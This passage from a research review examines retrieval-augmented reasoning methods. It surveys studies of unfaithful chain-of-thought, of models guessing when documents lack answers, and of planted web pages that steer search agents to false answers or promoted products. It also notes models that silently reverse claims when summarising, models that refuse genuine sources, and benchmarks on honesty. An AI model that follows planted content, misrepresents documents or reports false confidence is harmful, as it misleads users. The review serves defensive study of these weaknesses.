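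The final prompt may be partly responsible. It ends with "The answer is", so the model has to choose a label immediately, without first writing that April is not June. The chain contains the evidence but doesn't compare it with the claim. Prompting the model to write this comparison first might avoid some of the errors.

Li and colleagues reply that all language models make reasoning errors, and that users can swap in a more advanced model because the method is modular. This is probably right for a case as simple as Anne Sullivan's. But later research suggests that a stronger model won't always base its answer on the reasoning it is given.

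Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found a close parallel in Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than the one Li and colleagues used. They gave models logic problems that required applying a rule several times in a row, and some of the rules had made-up names. On 450 seven-step problems, Claude gave 31 wrong answers, and in all 31 the written steps were correct.

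When Rao and colleagues showed Claude those chains in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced, it answered correctly every time. In a separate run, telling the model to look up and state the result of every step cut the errors from 34 in 300 problems to none. Changing the model also worked, since GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors at that length. So the reply about swapping models has some merit, but a better prompt fixed the problem without a new model.

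Size alone is a poor guide to choosing a model. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed arguments into the reasoning of 12 open models. An output passed only if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model explained any later change of position. Overall, 49.7% of outputs failed. The larger Qwen3 model had a higher pass rate than the smaller one (73% vs. 42%), but in OpenAI's gpt-oss family the larger model had a lower pass rate (28% vs. 32%).

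In two model families, adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered the pass rate by more than 10 points. Some failures in this test are harmless, because a model that silently ignores a bad argument may well give the right answer. But Chain-of-Knowledge inserts reasoning that is supposed to be better than the model's own, so a model that ignored it would lose the benefit of the correction.

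There is also evidence that answers often depend on the written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this with a procedure similar to Chain-of-Knowledge's. They gave small Qwen3 models invented facts and questions that required two to six lookups, changed one step in the model's written reasoning, and let the model continue from there. The final answer changed to match the edit 88.2% of the time with the 4-billion-parameter model and 67.6% of the time with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

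A stricter test, which altered the model's internal activity at that step instead of the text, gave 76.9% and 54.8%. These figures are probably higher than they would be for real questions. The facts were about made-up words, so the models had learned nothing in training that could conflict with the edited step, whereas ChatGPT may already associate a film with a different director.

The timing of a correction also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined steps where a model's written reasoning did not match an internal signal of its answer. Depending on the model, 37.4% to 75.4% of these steps were written after the answer had settled. Replacing the text of steps written after that point made almost no difference to accuracy.

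Chain-of-Knowledge partly avoids this problem by correcting the first sentence before the model writes the second, and by starting a fresh prompt for the final answer. Its short chains also help. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that current reasoning models, which write longer chains, can often recover their answer from other steps after one important step changes. A mistake that appears in several places could survive a correction in the same way.

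The wording of a correction may also matter. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted misleading steps into the reasoning of six models. They counted how often a model either followed the step to its logical conclusion or openly rejected it and kept its original conclusion. In one test on graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B did one or the other 40% of the time when the inserted step read like an ordinary next step, and 69% when it read like a reconsideration. Chain-of-Knowledge replaces the faulty sentence without comment. Telling the model what mistake it made might work better.

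Editing the reasoning of the strongest commercial models may not be possible. Han and colleagues found that companies often protect their models' reasoning from outside changes. When the researchers put altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as the user's writing. Chain-of-Knowledge could still give such a model a corrected chain, but the model would read it as one more document and might reach a different answer through its own reasoning.

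## Missing, conflicting and false evidence, and what it means for safety

Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge both treat the text they retrieve as correct. Neither has a step that checks how reliable a source is, so a false passage could cause a true sentence in the reasoning chain to be replaced with a false one.

Both papers acknowledge the risk briefly. Zhao and colleagues warn that search results may contain toxic text. Li and colleagues raise misinformation and the manipulation of opinion, which they address by choosing authoritative sources. That suits medicine, where Chain-of-Knowledge can consult a reference site for doctors. It is harder for general questions, because Verify-and-Edit scored higher with Google than with Wikipedia, and Google's results include unvetted pages.

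Joty's group has since built systems that depend even more on retrieved text. In a CV from October 2025, Joty describes SFR-RAG, a model with 9 billion parameters that Salesforce tuned to base its answers on the documents it receives. SFR-DeepResearch is an agent trained with reinforcement learning to search the web, browse pages and run Python code by itself. Because it chooses its own pages, it also has to judge them. It scored 28.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

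### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, measured how models cope with poor documents. Joty is the last author of the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The test has about 4,900 questions, each with accompanying text, in three tasks:

- **Unanswerable (2,400 questions):** The text is on the right subject but lacks the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters used carpools or public transport in 2009, and the text has figures only for 2015. The correct response is "unknown".
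- **Inconsistent (1,500):** Two versions of a passage support different answers, and the correct response is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual (1,000):** A fabricated text supports a wrong answer to a school science question, for instance that wood floats because it is magnetic. The model scores a point for giving the wrong answer, since the prompt tells it to use only the text.

GPT-4o wrote the altered passages, and a smaller model checked that each supported the intended answer and no other. For the first two tasks, three paid annotators also judged the items, and the majority decided. For the counterfactual task, a program checked only that the words of the answer appeared in the text. The exact phrase appeared in 68.9% of the texts, and the pattern of results was the same on those alone.

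Ming and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of them, with ranks for the counterfactual task.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual (rank of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% | 17 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 54.6% | 24.9% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9% | 56.3% | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 37.2% | 6 |
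| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% | 9 |

The best models nearly always noticed a conflict, but they often invented an answer when the text had none, even though the prompt told them to write "unknown". Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, and the best score on the unanswerable task rose to 71.8%. Some of the very low scores are partly due to how the models worded their refusals. Phi-3-medium reaches 25.3% if other ways of declining count, but that looser list includes the bare word "not", so it probably counts some real answers as refusals.

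Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family on unanswerable questions, but often did worse on the counterfactual task. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored highest on that task. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the science questions right with no text, but gave the fabricated text's answer only 47.5% of the time. Stronger models probably answer from the science they learned in training, despite the instruction.

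Telling a model to look for conflicts can also make it less accurate if there are none. When Ming and colleagues added this instruction to questions with ordinary, consistent text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

The unanswerable task most closely resembles the way Verify-and-Edit fails. A search often finds a passage on the right subject that lacks the needed fact. If the model fills the gap from memory, its guess enters the reasoning chain as a correction.

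Newer models still do this. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked each question twice, once with sufficient text and once with the key information missing. They tested 39 open models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. Based on the averages in their results, 34 of the 39 (35 according to the paper's text) answered when the key information was missing more often than they declined to answer when the text was sufficient.

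Reasoning often made models more likely to answer when the text was insufficient. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of such questions with reasoning off and 57% with it on, though the smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training which rewards only correct answers teaches models to guess. Training on matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient texts helped a lot. On multi-hop questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered when the text was sufficient and declined when it was not in 37.7% of pairs before this training and 71.5% after.

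### Planted web pages

A search agent may also find pages that somebody wrote to mislead it. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* is a study of this risk. (Salesforce's *Shafiq Joty*, a profile page, lists the study among Joty's articles and gives it four authors.)

The agents used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. The researchers took 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require many searches. For each question, they chose a wrong answer from another model and fabricated documents supporting it. The agents searched a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

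When the researchers put a planted document directly into the search results, the agents returned the planted answer about 80% of the time. In a more realistic test, the agents had to come across the planted documents among more than 100,000 clean ones. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. With less closely targeted documents, the rate of planted answers was 18.5%.

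The 22.9% figure somewhat overstates the damage, because accuracy fell by only 12.9 points. Many of the other planted answers probably replaced answers that were already wrong. The questions were also very hard for these models, and on an easier question an agent would find more good evidence against a false page.

More troublingly, the agents searched less and reported higher confidence after finding a planted document. They tended to look for confirmation of the document, and often gave its answer even when they found none. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has misled it.

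Salesforce suggests using a separate evaluator to check answers, or training models on adversarial examples. It also points to its own "trust layer" for agents, but reports no tests of these defences.

In the independent study *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models. They gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with planted content promoting a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted choice, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%. Because planted content always appeared in the results, these rates are more fairly compared with Salesforce's 80%, although the tasks were very different.

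Prompting the model to examine its sources reduced the success rate, but not to zero. Cross-checking was also an imperfect safeguard, because many models treated agreement between planted pages as independent confirmation.

Too much suspicion also causes errors. In a smaller test about add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine platform, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted content. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

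### Should a model follow a false document?

A model with a perfect score on FaithEval's counterfactual task would repeat any claim in a document, which counts as a successful attack in the planted-page study.

The two tests are compatible because they give the model different jobs. FaithEval's prompt asks for an answer based only on the text, whereas someone using a search agent wants to know what is true. A good model would do both, depending on the request. In the earlier example of the Olympics on Mars, the user asked what the document said, but most real requests don't specify which job the user wants. Joty's 2023 methods don't fit either job neatly, since they try to reach the truth by following a text.

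Current models do seem to trade one behaviour for the other. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one version and dispute in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted every planted recommendation, faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the disputed documents, 32.3 percentage points lower than for the accepted ones. This was the largest gap of any model given a plain request for a summary.

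The way a model departs from a document matters as well as how often it does so. A refusal is annoying, but a silent reversal misleads the reader about what the document says. On safety-related and socially sensitive topics, Claude openly refused to summarise 46.6% of the disputed documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open research model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%.

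*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple rule for deciding when to trust a document. The model keeps its own answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise takes the document's answer. The six question sets included TriviaQA, which covers well-known facts, and the much harder ClashEval. With no document, GPT-4o got 90.7% right on TriviaQA and 39.0% on ClashEval.

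| Questions and approach | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, document in the prompt | 96.0% | 23.3% |
| TriviaQA, confidence rule | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| ClashEval, document in the prompt | 84.7% | 24.7% |
| ClashEval, confidence rule | 61.6% | 40.6% |

Which approach is better depends on how many documents are false. If *p* is the share that are false, accuracy on TriviaQA is 96.0 − 72.7*p* with the document added to the prompt and 93.0 − 5.0*p* with the rule. The two are equal when about 4% of documents are false, and the same calculation for ClashEval gives 59%. A model should therefore give less weight to a document that contradicts its own answer on subjects where its answers are usually correct.

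The rule resembles the self-consistency check in Verify-and-Edit and Chain-of-Knowledge, and has the same weakness: it doesn't catch confident answers based on outdated knowledge. But skipping confident answers also protects the correct ones from false documents. Checking more answers would weaken that protection unless the sources were reliable.

Models can rely too readily on medical documents. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, another drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They then asked nine models to compare outcomes "given these studies". The models mostly answered as if the evidence were genuine, even when the supposed treatment was heroin or a bowling ball. A prompt encouraging scepticism made little difference, and no model's use of the answer "uncertain" rose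 by more than 13 percentage points on average.

A literal answer to that question is defensible, because the question is about the studies. But a patient might take the answer as advice, and a doctor who read such a report would say something was wrong with it. Mo and colleagues call the boundary between faithfulness and safety unclear and offer no general rule.

Often a model could report what a document claims and add that the claim is probably false. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful. Such a disclaimer would also warn a user about a planted page. Neither Chain-of-Knowledge nor Verify-and-Edit provides for such a warning, but recording the disagreement and telling the user about it would be a modest change.

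### Is factuality a safety property?

Joty's papers make a practical case for accuracy. Ming and colleagues write that wrong or unsupported answers can erode users' trust and have severe consequences in healthcare, finance and law. Salesforce adds that one compromised source could spread misinformation to every user whose agent retrieves it. These harms are real, but AI safety researchers also worry about models that deliberately deceive people, which is a problem of honesty rather than factuality.

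In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) distinguished truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest one states what it believes. A model that gives an outdated answer because its training data are old is honest but wrong. They favoured standards of truthfulness partly for reasons of enforcement, since an outsider can compare a statement with the facts without knowing what the system believes.

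In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty directly. They asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else and looked for contradictions. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

Retrieval can expose a lie, since a false statement conflicts with a good source whatever the motive behind it, but Joty's two methods would be poor at detecting lies. A model that told the same lie in all five samples would never trigger a check. If a check did happen, the same model would write the correction and could repeat the lie.

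It is also unclear whether work on factuality adds much to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, closely tracked capability. The researchers warned that developers could present ordinary progress as safety progress, and argued that safety research should aim at properties that do not already improve with capability.

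The finding suggests that some false answers will become rarer without special effort, which weakens the case for counting all work on accuracy as safety research. False answers can still do harm, but the stronger reply is that some parts of factuality do not follow capability closely. In a rough check using FaithEval's published rankings of 18 models, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the FaithEval score was 0.60 for inconsistent texts, 0.25 for unanswerable ones and −0.44 for counterfactual ones. With so few models, only the first correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance. Ordinary accuracy here also covers only one type of question, unlike the broad measure in *Safetywashing*.

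Declining to answer helps a user who would have acted on a wrong answer, but a capability score would miss this gain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five training methods under the same conditions and found no substantial gains in factuality. The model trained with one of them, FLAME, was correct more often on the questions it attempted, but only because it declined more, and its overall accuracy did not change.

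Resistance to planted evidence is perhaps the property most clearly related to safety, because it involves an adversary and a stronger model does not seem to be automatically more resistant. In tests, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the planted choice in 21.2% of cases, while GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, did so in 6.4%.
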